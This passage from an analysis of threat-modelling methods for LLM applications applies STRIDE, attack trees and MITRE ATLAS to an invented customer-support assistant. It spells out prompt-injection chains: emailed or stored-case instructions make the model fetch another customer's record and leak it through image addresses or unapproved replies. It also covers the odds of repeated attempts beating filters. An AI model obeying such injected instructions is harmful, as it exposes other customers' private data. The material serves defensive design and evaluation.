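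The published analyses leave such errors out. The security consultant GTKlondike wrote *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* in 2023 for the AI Village, a community of AI security specialists. GTKlondike argues that a model which predicts likely words will sometimes make things up, and treats this as a known limitation to plan around, not a vulnerability. Nagaraja and Bahsi put overreliance on the model out of scope and assume that its outputs are trustworthy, which is odd because their paper treats data coming out of the model as untrusted. Moia and colleagues exclude harms such as hate speech to focus on security and privacy.

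These exclusions are consistent with STRIDE's origin. Shostack wrote in 2008 that the mapping concentrates on problems that Microsoft releases updates to fix, and that other organisations might extend or replace it. A false statement about refunds does not fall into that category. Excluding it is harder to defend in a review of a support desk, where a wrong answer is probably the most frequent failure and harms the customer equally whether or not an attacker caused it.

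A team can follow Shostack's suggestion and add its own question to the table: "What happens if this content is wrong and nobody attacked us?" Asking this about flow 12, which carries policy replies past the approval step, leads the team straight to the exemption. Shostack's broader question, "What can go wrong?", already covers errors that no attacker caused, so the gap exists only when a team treats the six STRIDE letters as a complete answer.

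### A boundary inside the model, or around it

A trust boundary needs two sides, but the model receives everything in flow 3 as one text. When an ordinary process handles both trusted and untrusted data, an analyst can diagram its internals in more detail and mark the boundary there. This would not help with the model, because it has no separate component for reading instructions. SecureFlag's *Threat Modeling AI Across LLMs and Autonomous Agents* (2026) similarly argues that STRIDE works well when a team can map how information moves and where the boundaries lie, and that AI undermines this.

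Threat modellers usually draw the trust boundary around the whole model. GTKlondike's 2023 diagram shows outside sources of text, the model, server-side functions and private data, with a boundary between the model and each of the other three. Text crosses the boundary with the outside world in both directions, so the team should distrust the model's output as much as the user's input. Nagaraja and Bahsi also draw a boundary around the model, one of eight in their diagram.

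This reply works well for anything the application does with the model's output. Moving the boundary makes flows 3 and 4 cross it, so the customer number in flow 4 becomes an untrusted value that the application must check or replace. The draft also becomes untrusted, so the web page should not load its images. Both changes fit Hernan and colleagues' definition of a boundary, in which you don't trust what is on the other side.

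The boundary shows where to put a check, but not what the check should look for. The check can't tell which parts of a reply came from the company's policy and which parts a stranger influenced, so the application has to treat the whole reply as if the least trusted author had written it.

The model's reply may contain the most confidential thing in its input, since GTKlondike warns that "anything presented to an LLM can be retrieved by a user". The support assistant gives the model three old cases, which probably belong to other customers, and no check on free text will reliably detect a detail from one of them. The team has to act before flow 3, by removing personal details from old cases or by retrieving only the cases that this customer may read.

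Some outputs also can't be checked independently. An application can verify a customer number, but if it uses the model to judge whether a complaint is serious, it has nothing to compare the judgement with. A trust boundary around the model marks that judgement as untrusted, but the application still needs it, so the team has to involve a person or limit what the application does based on it.

The boundary around the model therefore makes STRIDE usable for most of the support assistant's design, and leaving it out would be the worst mistake a team could make in the diagram. It shows the team where to apply NIST's advice to assume malicious output, but it doesn't solve prompt injection.

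GTKlondike's analysis was a starting point, and parts of it are now dated. It omits denial of service, and none of its seven vulnerabilities concerns logging. It covers the risk of users reading private data through the model but not of customers writing to that data, which is what makes the support assistant's case store dangerous. It also excludes training data poisoning for lack of a real example. Its advice on data access has held up better. It recommends enforcing the usual permission checks outside the model, as though the model were an ordinary user (for the support assistant, the customer who wrote the email).

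### Adding severity scores

A list of threats doesn't show which to address first, so some analysts add scores. Tete (2024), in *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications*, combines STRIDE with DREAD, which rates a threat's damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tete rates unauthorised access with fake credentials as high for damage and reproducibility and medium for exploitability. Nagaraja and Bahsi object that the analysis doesn't link threats to particular components. Shostack had criticised DREAD years earlier for adding numbers without defining their scales and so making a judgement look like a calculation.

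Moia and colleagues apply STRIDE to four deployments: developing a model for a chatbot, running a chatbot on a user's device, an application that calls a model in the cloud, and an agent that assists a user. They also use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10 with defined inputs, such as the access an attacker needs.

The scores change with the design. Impersonating a user scores 6.4 for the cloud application and 5.0 for the on-device chatbot, where an attacker would need the device or malware on it. In the agent deployment, the email that makes the agent run code scores 7.1. The support assistant can't run code, so its team should not copy that score. The cloud application's entry for malicious web content that changes the model's behaviour is a closer match and scores 5.9.

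The review acknowledges that CVSS has limits here. An insider threat gets the same score whether the company runs its own servers or rents them, although more people have access in the second case. Missing logs score between 5.0 and 5.5 in the cloud application and agent deployments. Moia and colleagues describe poor logging as a risk and not a threat in itself, because it prevents a company from noticing attacks. A team that worked strictly from the highest score down would postpone logging, and then could not tell whether the higher-scoring threats had already occurred.

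### Extensions for AI systems

Two different methods share the name STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani developed the older one, which extends STRIDE with AI-specific assets in data collection, model training and deployment, according to *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026). It suits a company that trains its own models, because an ordinary diagram of the finished product leaves out the training data. A team that rents a model has little to enter for those stages.

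*STRIDE-AI* (2026) reinterprets the STRIDE categories for generative AI. Tampering covers contaminated training data as well as code changes, and elevation of privilege becomes jailbreaking. The team applying the method maps the flows from incoming data to the model's output, tags "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries", lists the threats at each one, builds attack trees and chooses defences by risk score. The method also prescribes testing tools, including Garak, which sends known jailbreak prompts to a model.

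The tag is useful because it distinguishes a boundary where a filter usually works from one where the application always enforces a rule. Equating elevation of privilege with jailbreaking is riskier, because the support assistant's lookup tool gives customers access to other people's records without any jailbreak. The model may pass every Garak test while the tool still exposes those records. A team should keep the original meaning of elevation of privilege and add jailbreaking to it.

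*ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh letter, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, unsafe tool calls and subversion of the model's reasoning. It also automates the analysis with models that read architecture diagrams. The new letter ensures that a team considers prompt injection even if it would not have thought of it under tampering. However, A names a family of attacks, whereas the other six letters each name a broken property, so an email that uses prompt injection to leak a record belongs under both A and information disclosure.

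MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, departs further from STRIDE. SecureFlag counts it and the OWASP list among the frameworks designed specifically for AI risks. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the surrounding ecosystem of other agents, and the analyst looks for threats within and between them. One layer covers data operations, which would include the store of past cases, and another covers evaluation and observability, where the missing log belongs. A team with several cooperating agents would gain more from MAESTRO than the support desk, whose five processes fit on one sheet. The layers describe agent systems in general, so the team would still need its own diagram.

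## Attack trees and chains of steps

STRIDE checks one part of the support assistant at a time, so a team can finish all 91 checks without noticing that several modest flaws combine into a serious one. An attack tree instead starts with something an attacker wants. The team asks what would achieve it, then repeats the question for each answer until the steps are concrete. In the textbook chapter *Attack Trees* (2014), Shostack presents the technique as an alternative to STRIDE and as a way to organise threats found by other means.

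### Schneier's safe

Engineers had long used similar diagrams, called fault trees, to analyse accidents. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) gave the security version its usual form, using a safe as the example. The root of the tree is the goal, opening the safe, and its branches are four ways to do that: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or tamper with its installation so that it opens easily later. Any one is enough, so the root is an OR node. At an AND node, the thief must complete every branch. To overhear the combination, for instance, the thief must listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers aloud.

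The team then gives each leaf (a step with nothing below it) a value and carries the values upward. If the value is cost, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch, because a sensible attacker would choose that one, and an AND node takes the sum of its branches:

- cost of an OR node = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₖ)
- cost of an AND node = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

The value at the root is the cost of the cheapest attack. Schneier also uses yes-or-no values, such as whether a step is possible or needs special equipment, and combines them with costs. In his example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the attacker can switch to a $60,000 alternative, presumably hiring thugs to make threats. The cheapest such attack then costs only $40,000 more than before.

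He finds the same pattern in PGP, a program for encrypting email. People worried about the length of its encryption keys, but his tree contains much easier attacks, such as recording what the victim types.

### A tree for the support assistant

The attacker's goal in the support assistant's tree is to read another customer's record. The attacker is a customer who will accept any other customer's data, and the application always replies to the sender's address. The tree measures the attacker's effort in hours, and all the figures are invented. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage on attack trees from a book about server security, suggests that time is a more useful measure than money when the attacker has the skills to work without hiring anyone.

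- Read another customer's record (any of A to D): 8
  - A. Instruct the model by email (all three steps): 8
    - Write an email containing an instruction that the model follows: 4
    - Make the lookup tool open another customer's record: 2
    - Get the record out (any): 2
      - Put it in the address of an image on the draft page: 2
      - Make the reply pass as a policy answer, which skips approval: 3
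      - Rely on a staff member to approve the reply without noticing: 10
  - B. Instruct the model through a past case (all three steps): 15
    - Get a case containing the instruction closed, stored and later retrieved: 12
    - Get a record into the model's input (either): 1
      - Make the lookup tool open a record that the attacker chose: 2
      - Wait for another customer to write, and use the record that the assistant opens for that customer: 1
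    - Put the record in the address of an image on the draft page: 2
  - C. Pose as the other customer (both steps): 18
    - Collect enough personal details to be convincing: 10
    - Persuade a member of staff to read out the record: 8
  - D. Use a staff account (both steps): 30
    - Steal a password: 25
    - Reach the internal page from outside and log in: 5

The quickest attack takes 8 hours. The attacker emails an instruction, the model opens someone else's record, and the draft page sends that record out in an image request.

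Branch B chains three of the assistant's flaws. The unchecked store brings the attacker's instruction to the model while the model is answering another user, the lookup tool opens a record, and an image on the draft page carries the data out. Each flaw alone would do limited harm, because the store only holds text, the lookup tool sends nothing outside the company, and the draft page can't leak a record the model never received.

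The second option under B's middle step is easy to miss. If the attacker's text is already in the store, the lookup tool doesn't have to open the wrong record. When the next customer writes in, the assistant correctly opens that customer's own record, which to the attacker is already another customer's record.

### What the formal semantics guarantees

Two people can draw different trees for the same system, so analysts need to know whether both trees will lead to the same answer. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) resolved this by defining a tree as a set of attacks, each a collection of leaf steps that together reach the root. The intermediate nodes only show how the analyst grouped the steps.

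The tree for the support assistant stands for seven attacks.

| Attack | Steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Email, chosen record, image | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 |
| A2 | Email, chosen record, policy reply | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| A3 | Email, chosen record, careless approval | 4 + 2 + 10 = 16 |
| B1 | Past case, chosen record, image | 12 + 2 + 2 = 16 |
| B2 | Past case, the other customer's own record, image | 12 + 1 + 2 = 15 |
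| C | Personal details, persuasion | 10 + 8 = 18 |
| D | Stolen password, login | 25 + 5 = 30 |

Mauw and Oostdijk proved that trees representing the same attacks have the same root value if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. Cost meets this condition because x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z). In branch B, adding up the tree gives 12 + min(2, 1) + 2 = 15, and taking the smaller of B1 and B2 also gives 15. A team can therefore rearrange its tree for readability without changing the result.

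Some sensible-looking values don't meet the condition. Their counterexample is the cost of defending against all the attacks, where the defender blocks the lowest-cost step of each attack and adds up the costs. Suppose that in branch A it takes three days to restrict the lookup tool, one to block images, two to send policy replies for approval and five to train staff to spot stray records, while nothing reliably stops the email. Calculating up the tree gives 3 days, because closing all three exits would take longer than restricting the lookup tool. The list of attacks gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 days, because it counts a separate defence for each attack. A team that wants to compare defences should check which attacks each one stops instead of calculating defence costs up the tree.

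The definition also ignores the order of steps, although in branch B the case must enter the store before the other customer writes. And as Mantel and Probst (2019) point out, it doesn't relate the steps to the attacker's goal. If the team had forgotten that the record must leave the company, they would have correctly calculated a total of 6 hours for branch A, but the tree would have described an attack that fails.

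### Which change removes the most paths

The next table shows how many of the seven attacks each change removes, and the cost of the cheapest attack that remains.

| Change | Attacks removed | Cheapest attack left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 hours (A1) |
| Require approval for policy replies | 1 | 8 hours (A1) |
| Keep customers' words out of the store | 2 | 8 hours (A1) |
| Block images from unknown addresses | 3 | 9 hours (A2) |
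| Let the lookup tool open only the sender's record | 4 | 15 hours (B2) |
| Restrict the lookup tool and block images | 5 | 18 hours (C) |

Restricting the lookup tool removes the most paths and nearly doubles the cost of the cheapest path. This assumes the application verifies the sender's address, because a forged address would otherwise reopen the route.

Blocking images removes almost as many attacks, but the easiest remaining attack takes only an hour longer, because the attacker can send the record out in a policy reply instead. Neither change is enough alone. B2 still works after the team restricts the lookup tool, and the tool behaves as designed throughout that attack. With both changes in place, the attacker has to deceive a person or steal a password, which were risks before the company had a language model.

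Schneier's what-if method also applies to filters. Suppose the team installs an email filter and estimates that getting an instruction past it takes 16 more hours. Planted cases also arrive by email, so branch A now takes 24 hours and branch B takes 31, which leaves C as the quickest attack at 18 hours. By this calculation, the filter is as good as restricting the lookup tool and blocking images together. The result depends on the 16-hour estimate, and so on treating the filter like a steel door that takes a certain time to cut through.

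### Repeated attempts against a filter

Each attempt to get past a filter has some chance p of succeeding. If an attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is (1 - p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 - (1 - p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 - 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
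|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

If each email succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, so a filter that is ten times better makes the attacker send ten times as many emails. At p = 1%, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average. A script that rewords and sends one email a minute would make them in under two hours, with little attention from the attacker. The estimate of 16 hours was therefore far too high, unless something other than the filter limits the number of attempts.

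In branch B, each attempt takes even less effort. The attacker plants one case, and the model may follow its instruction each time the assistant retrieves it. If a popular question causes 300 retrievals, the attacker gets 300 attempts from that one case, spread over ordinary customers' emails, so nobody would see a burst of suspicious traffic.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so p stays the same whatever happened on earlier ones. Real attempts break this assumption, which can make the formula's figure too high or too low. If the attacker sends the same email 300 times to a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text, the last 299 attempts add nothing. In an extreme case, there may be a 1% chance that the filter has a blind spot for this kind of attack, and otherwise it has none. The attacker's overall chance is then 1% whether they send one email or 300,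 although the formula gives 95% for 300. An attacker who learns from failures raises p over time, and the formula then gives too low a figure. A team that measured p with a fixed set of test prompts would not know which case applied, so it should treat 95% as a warning that the risk can grow with many attempts, not as a forecast.

In Schneier's possible-or-impossible version of the tree, the team should mark a step behind a filter as possible. A control closes a branch only if it works whatever the model outputs, as when the server removes every outside image or the application chooses the customer number itself. A random eight-digit code can also close a branch, even though it can be guessed, because its designer can calculate the risk in advance. Each guess has a one in 100 million chance, so 300 guesses succeed about 0.0003% of the time. Nobody can make that calculation for an inventive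 stranger trying to fool a language model.

Filters are still useful in the tree because they reduce p, and rate limits reduce n. If both are small, the risk may be acceptable for a minor goal, but the team should write both numbers next to the step.

Schneier lists the probability of success among the values a node can have, but it is harder to calculate up a tree than cost. Suppose a planted email works half the time, and the attacker then has two exits that each work half the time. Calculating up the tree gives 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. Treating it as two separate attacks with a 25% chance each gives 1 - 0.75², or about 44%, because the email is counted as two independent tries. The rule for combining probabilities fails Mauw and Oostdijk's condition. Teams can avoid the problem by computing only the most likely single attack, multiplying at AND nodes and taking the largest value at OR nodes.

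### MITRE ATLAS as a source of branches

The team still has to think of the branches, but it can take some from MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the OWASP list refers to. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes the catalogue as a grid. Each column is a tactic, the attacker's objective at one stage, such as gaining initial access or stealing data, and lists techniques for achieving it. ATLAS takes 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers how much of the model an attacker can reach, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as building a copy of the model to practise on.

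The size of MITRE ATLAS depends on the counting method. An archived copy of MITRE's data file, *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques in the May 2026 release. In August 2026, EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) gave 170 techniques, apparently including sub-techniques, along with 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025, so the number of techniques grew by about half in the eight months to May 2026. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, attribute part of the growth to work on agents and language models, and report that MITRE now publishes updates monthly. CyberDefenders recommends citing the release instead of a fixed number.

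Several steps in the support assistant's tree have close equivalents in ATLAS.

| Step in the tree | Closest ATLAS technique |
|---|---|
| Email with an instruction for the model | LLM Prompt Injection, indirect |
| Instruction in a stored case | False RAG Entry Injection, AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| Making the lookup tool open a record | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Record in an image address | LLM Response Rendering |
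| Using a stolen staff password | Valid Accounts |

*SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, excludes most of these techniques because they describe how the text arrives or what the attacker wants, not the injected text itself. That suits them to an attack tree, whose branches describe delivery and purpose.

ATLAS can also help a team find branches missing from its attack tree. EC-Council's selection includes RAG Credential Harvesting, in which an attacker makes a retrieval system reveal passwords stored in its documents. If a member of staff ever pasted a login into a support case, the assistant's store contains that login. An attacker could send an email that makes the model repeat it (4 hours plus 1 for the wording) in a reply that passes as a policy answer (3 hours). Stealing a password then takes 8 hours instead of 25, and branch D falls from 30 hours to 13. Restricting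 the lookup tool and blocking images were supposed to raise the quickest attack to 18 hours, but with both changes in place, branch D is now the quickest at 13. It relies on the exemption for policy replies, which hardly mattered in the earlier comparison of changes.

The case studies help with AND nodes because they list techniques in the order the attackers used them. In a Microsoft exercise that CyberDefenders recounts, the company's own testers queried an internal model until they could build a working copy of it. They then found inputs that the copy handled badly and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. In an attack tree, these three steps would form a single AND branch, so blocking any one of them would have stopped the attack.

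A catalogue can't contain a team's own design decisions, though. ATLAS includes misuse of an agent's tools, but the team has to discover for itself that its lookup tool accepts any customer number. A company that rents its model can mostly ignore the many entries about training data or access to a model's weights. Each technique has a maturity grade based on the evidence for its use, and the lowest grade, "feasible", covers techniques that have worked only in research. A small team can use the grades to decide which entries to read first.

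### Missing goals, growth and guessed values

A tree covers only the goal at its root. The tree for the support assistant doesn't cover an attacker who wants to read other customers' old cases, send abuse in the company's name or run up the bill for the model. Schneier deals with this by drawing a separate tree for each goal and reusing the parts they share. Branches A and B could supply much of a tree for sending a false reply, for example. But someone has to think of each goal first. No attacker wants the model to invent a refund deadline by accident, so that flaw can't appear under any attacker's goal, though the missing approval does appear as a way to get stolen data out. The missing log doesn't appear either, because the attacker doesn't need to do anything about it. It affects the attacker's chance of being caught, which the team would have to add to the steps as a second value.

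The number of attacks in a tree also grows quickly. An AND node with three steps, each of which has three alternatives, has nine leaves but represents 27 attacks, and a fourth such step makes 81. In branch A, adding email attachments as a second way to deliver the instruction would add three attacks. Jürgenson and Willemson worked out how to calculate an attacker's exact expected gain from a tree with several values on each step, and they call the exponential growth in computation a serious drawback. The simple minimum-and-sum calculation avoids that problem, but people still have to read the tree. *ThreatForest* (2026) proposes that a group of AI agents generate the trees and match them to catalogues of attack techniques.

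It is less clear how much work an attack tree takes. O'Reilly's book praises attack trees as quick and easy to draw, and says there is no reason to stop at one. Schneier tells the analyst to give the tree to someone else, add their ideas, and repeat, "possibly over the course of several months". Both can be right, because a first sketch may take an afternoon, but a tree needs more than one reader if its gaps matter to a decision.

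The guessed values are the most serious problem for a team that wants a ranking. Schneier expects painstaking research behind each value, but a product team will usually make the numbers up in a meeting. In the tree for the support assistant, restricting the lookup tool ranked above blocking images because the quickest remaining attack took 15 hours instead of 9, but that assumes planting a case takes 12 hours. If it takes 4, B2 becomes the quickest attack at 7 hours. Restricting the lookup tool doesn't affect B2, while blocking images raises the minimum to 9 hours. The ranking reverses when planting a case takes less than 6 hours. The team therefore only needs a reasonable judgement of whether it takes more or less than that, which a tester could check by planting a harmless case. The number of attacks each change removes doesn't depend on these estimates, but it does depend on how finely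 the team divided the steps.

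## What studies have measured about these methods

The support assistant is an invented example, so it can show how a method might lead a team to a flaw, but not how often real teams find such flaws, how long they take or how many false alarms they raise.

Studies of these methods need someone to do the review, a system to review and a list of correct answers. They usually report precision (the share of reported threats that are correct), recall (the share of real threats that the analyst reports) and productivity (correct threats found per hour). When the list is a published set of risks, the share that a method finds is called its coverage. The results depend largely on which list is used, and in 2025 Jedrzejewski and colleagues wrote that the field had no agreed benchmark for evaluating a threat model.

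### Three methods on a small firm's email system

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, a July 2026 study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, looked at a system much like the support assistant. The system, a small firm's product, reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, checks them for duplicates, and writes market reports tailored to each client. Language models rented from Microsoft's cloud do part of the work.

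The researchers searched the literature in June 2025, found 337 papers and ended up with eight that described usable methods. They applied three of these, all published in 2024:

- The AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) framework sorts a system's assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE-based threats and mitigations for each group.
- ADMIn, short for Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input, treats those three as the places where an attacker can strike and supplies a fixed set of attacks for each.
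- ThreatFinderAI adds AI assets such as prompts and pre-trained models to the data-flow diagram. It then builds attack graphs from outside catalogues, including MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange. It is the only one of the three with its own software.

The firm's diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Standard STRIDE would require 6 × 10 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 27 + 2 × 2 = 166 checks, compared with 91 for the support assistant. The researchers examined only four processes that use language models and the flows into and out of them, because AI-specific threats were most likely there. That part of the diagram would need at most 57 STRIDE checks. They left out all seven data stores, so a flaw like the support assistant's self-filling case store could have been found only by examining the flows into and out of it.

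They scored each method by the OWASP categories that its threats matched, using the 2025 edition of the list.

| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming and 3 outgoing flows |
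| Unbounded Consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |
| Supply Chain | None | None | None |
| Improper Output Handling | None | None | None |
| Excessive Agency | None | None | None |
| System Prompt Leakage | None | None | None |
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

AIaaS covered three of the nine categories that apply, and ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered four each. All three methods did best on threats that arrive through the model's input and worst on questions about where a component came from, what happens to the output and who relies on it.

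Some of these gaps matter for this product. The firm rents its models, but none of the methods has a symbol or a threat catalogue for supply-chain elements such as third-party libraries. The system also sends reports to customers, and none of the methods identified the possibility of a wrong report. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future methods to mark where flawed output can end up and who is responsible for checking it.

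Three of the support assistant's five flaws fall into the same gaps. Its image leak falls under improper output handling, its lookup tool under excessive agency and its policy replies under misinformation. If the results carry over, a team using any of the three methods would get little help with these flaws.

AIaaS scored lower than the others because of one judgement. The researchers gave it no credit for prompt injection, although it includes "evasion" attacks, which they describe as manipulating inputs that outsiders control in order to change the model's behaviour. That is close to a definition of prompt injection. The researchers left a category blank whenever the match was unclear, which is a sensible rule, but AIaaS would have tied with the others if they had counted this match. The study also didn't apply plain STRIDE, so it can't show that any of these methods improves on it.

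### What the firm's developers thought

Seven members of the firm's development team then read a report describing each method, the threats it had found and its OWASP coverage. They rated each method on a six-point scale for seven qualities, such as whether it found important threats, whether it gave clear mitigations and how much effort regular use would take.

ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven criteria, with especially good marks for finding AI-specific threats and effort. ADMIn scored below AIaaS for usefulness in finding threats, clarity of mitigations and fit with existing work. This may be because one of ADMIn's three attack areas concerns the model itself, which the firm doesn't build. All three methods got their lowest marks for threats involving human behaviour.

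These ratings are first impressions from people who had not used the methods, so their ratings of ThreatFinderAI's effort are the least reliable. They had also seen the coverage results, in which ThreatFinderAI did best, before they gave their ratings.

After seeing the results of three formal methods, the developers wrote that the most valuable findings were prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information. One said of leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". To adopt such a method, they wanted short training sessions, a link to their ticketing system and structured templates such as checklists, which would make it more like the short documents.

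### The trouble with scoring by an OWASP list

Measuring coverage of OWASP's categories favours methods built from OWASP's lists. A reviewer could reach 100% coverage by reading out the ten headings without looking at the system.

Real methods also have this advantage, though it is smaller. ThreatFinderAI draws on the OWASP AI Exchange, a sister project of the LLM list. Shared vocabulary also helps, because a method that uses the term "prompt injection" is easier to match to the category than one that uses "evasion".

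The score also excludes correct findings that are not on the list. A STRIDE analysis of the support assistant turns up its missing log eight times, but OWASP has no category for it, so a team that found it would get no credit. A STRIDE team could therefore do useful work and score lower than a team that had copied the OWASP headings.

The July study's bias favoured ThreatFinderAI, which still missed five of the nine categories. That is stronger evidence of a gap than a similar score from a method with no connection to OWASP would be. The bias makes the ranking of the three methods less reliable than the list of categories that all three missed.

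### Scoring against flaws that exist

Studies can also check threat modelling results against programs whose flaws are already known. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) uses two applications deliberately built with flaws for practice. AzureGoat, a cloud system, has 7 known flaws in the scored set, and VulnBank, an imitation bank, has 63, including 10 in its AI customer support.

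Researchers compared their own tool ThreMoLIA, running on GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a data-flow diagram using a fixed library. Neither tool had access to the list of flaws used for scoring. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one generated threat described it or the condition that made it possible.

| Application | Tool and input | Flaws covered |
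|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft tool | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 of 63 (73%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some project documentation | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more documentation | 52 of 63 (83%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, last two merged | 58 of 63 (92%) |
| VulnBank | Microsoft tool | 35 of 63 (56%) |

ThreMoLIA's best configurations found all ten flaws in the AI customer support assistant, while the Microsoft tool found none. The Microsoft tool did better on conventional problems, finding every flaw in session management and in code that runs in the browser. A team that relied on it to review the assistant would probably get sound advice about staff logins but no advice about the model.

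The fairest comparison on VulnBank is 46 flaws against 35, since both tools then had much the same input. The 92% figure combines two outputs that each had extra documentation. More documentation didn't always help, since the number of flaws found fell from 54 to 52. Those two outputs must have had 48 flaws in common, so the first included six that the second missed, and the second included four that the first missed. Running such a tool several times is therefore worthwhile.

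Coverage doesn't account for false alarms, so a tool that listed every catalogued threat would score 100%. Adamov and colleagues argue that ThreMoLIA has an automatic step to remove invented threats, and that the remaining threats may be valid even if they match no known flaw, because a system has no fixed number of threats. That is a fair point, but a small team still has to read the whole list, and the paper doesn't give its length. Adamov and colleagues leave measuring precision to a later paper.

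The researchers also evaluated their own tool, and on only two applications. Both are public, so GPT-5 may have seen descriptions of them in its training data. The researchers renamed the applications to make them harder to recognise, but a model could still recognise a familiar architecture.

Known flaws are a better test than a list of headings, but they include only what the maker of the test application thought to plant. An unchecked case store like the support assistant's would count only if the maker had thought of one. Another test is comparison with people. According to Adamov and colleagues, a 2026 benchmark by Van Landuyt and colleagues compared AI tools with experts and novices and found that no single way of prompting works best for threat modelling.

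### Language models that sort threats

Other researchers have tested the narrower skill of assigning a given threat to the right STRIDE categories. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) gave five models the names of six threats to 5G mobile networks. Each model decided whether each of the six categories applied to each threat, making 36 yes-or-no decisions. The researchers tried prompts with and without worked examples, and with and without internet search.

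Average accuracy rose from 63% with neither aid to 71% with both, and the best model averaged 72%. A program that always answered "no" would already score 61%, because 22 of the 36 reference answers are "no". With neither aid, the models' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 52%, lower than the 56% a program would get by always answering "yes".

Some of the apparent errors are disagreements about perspective. In one threat, an attacker impersonates part of the network to collect users' data. All five models called this spoofing, but the reference answer was information disclosure alone, because it takes the user's point of view. Many security engineers would agree with the models' answer, and the researchers accept that other classifications may be possible. Analysts similarly disagree about whether prompt injection is tampering.

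More worryingly, the models almost always identified only information disclosure when an attacker eavesdropped on a connection, whereas the reference answers included the spoofing and tampering that could follow. An application that drafts replies from old cases has threats of this kind, where a small leak or a planted sentence matters because of what it can lead to.

Worked examples helped, partly because one closely resembled a test threat and had the same categories. With examples and no internet search, every model got that threat completely right.

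All five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so the figures probably understate what current models can do. A follow-up, *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026), tested 52 combinations of model, prompt and settings on the same six threats. It doesn't settle what current models can do, because its eight models were all fairly small open ones, some with extra training on telecommunications or security texts.

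The specialised models didn't consistently beat the general ones. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling". Some outputs were unusable because they named categories outside STRIDE, gave a label that contradicted its explanation, were empty or resembled computer code. Models also rarely responded that they couldn't classify a threat.

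Sorting is a small part of the job, and a tool that assigns labels poorly could still be good at finding flaws. Adamov and colleagues' results suggest this, although they used a stronger model.

Models may be less suited to judging how serious a threat is. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared risk ratings from five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with those of human experts. The models' ratings were 1.66 lower than the experts' on average. Underrating every risk equally would not change the order of priorities, but if a model underrates some risks more than others, a team that follows its scores may postpone the wrong repairs.

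### STRIDE in the hands of students

Experiments with people show that STRIDE is slow and that results vary widely between the people using it. In 2015, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen published the first study to measure its performance, based on observing students. Later summaries of that study agree that the method was slow but differ on how well analysts found threats. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues report that it was relatively time-consuming and that analysts tended to miss threats, while Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, describe high precision and recall with low productivity.

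A later experiment with 110 students compared the two variants of the method, STRIDE per element and STRIDE per interaction. Mbaka and Tuma repeated it with 45 master's students. In both experiments the students analysed a home monitoring system that alerts its owner to events such as smoke. They drew a data-flow diagram, listed threats and categorised them. In the table, the figure for STRIDE per element comes first.

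| Average per team | Original, 110 students | Replication, 45 students |
|---|---|---|
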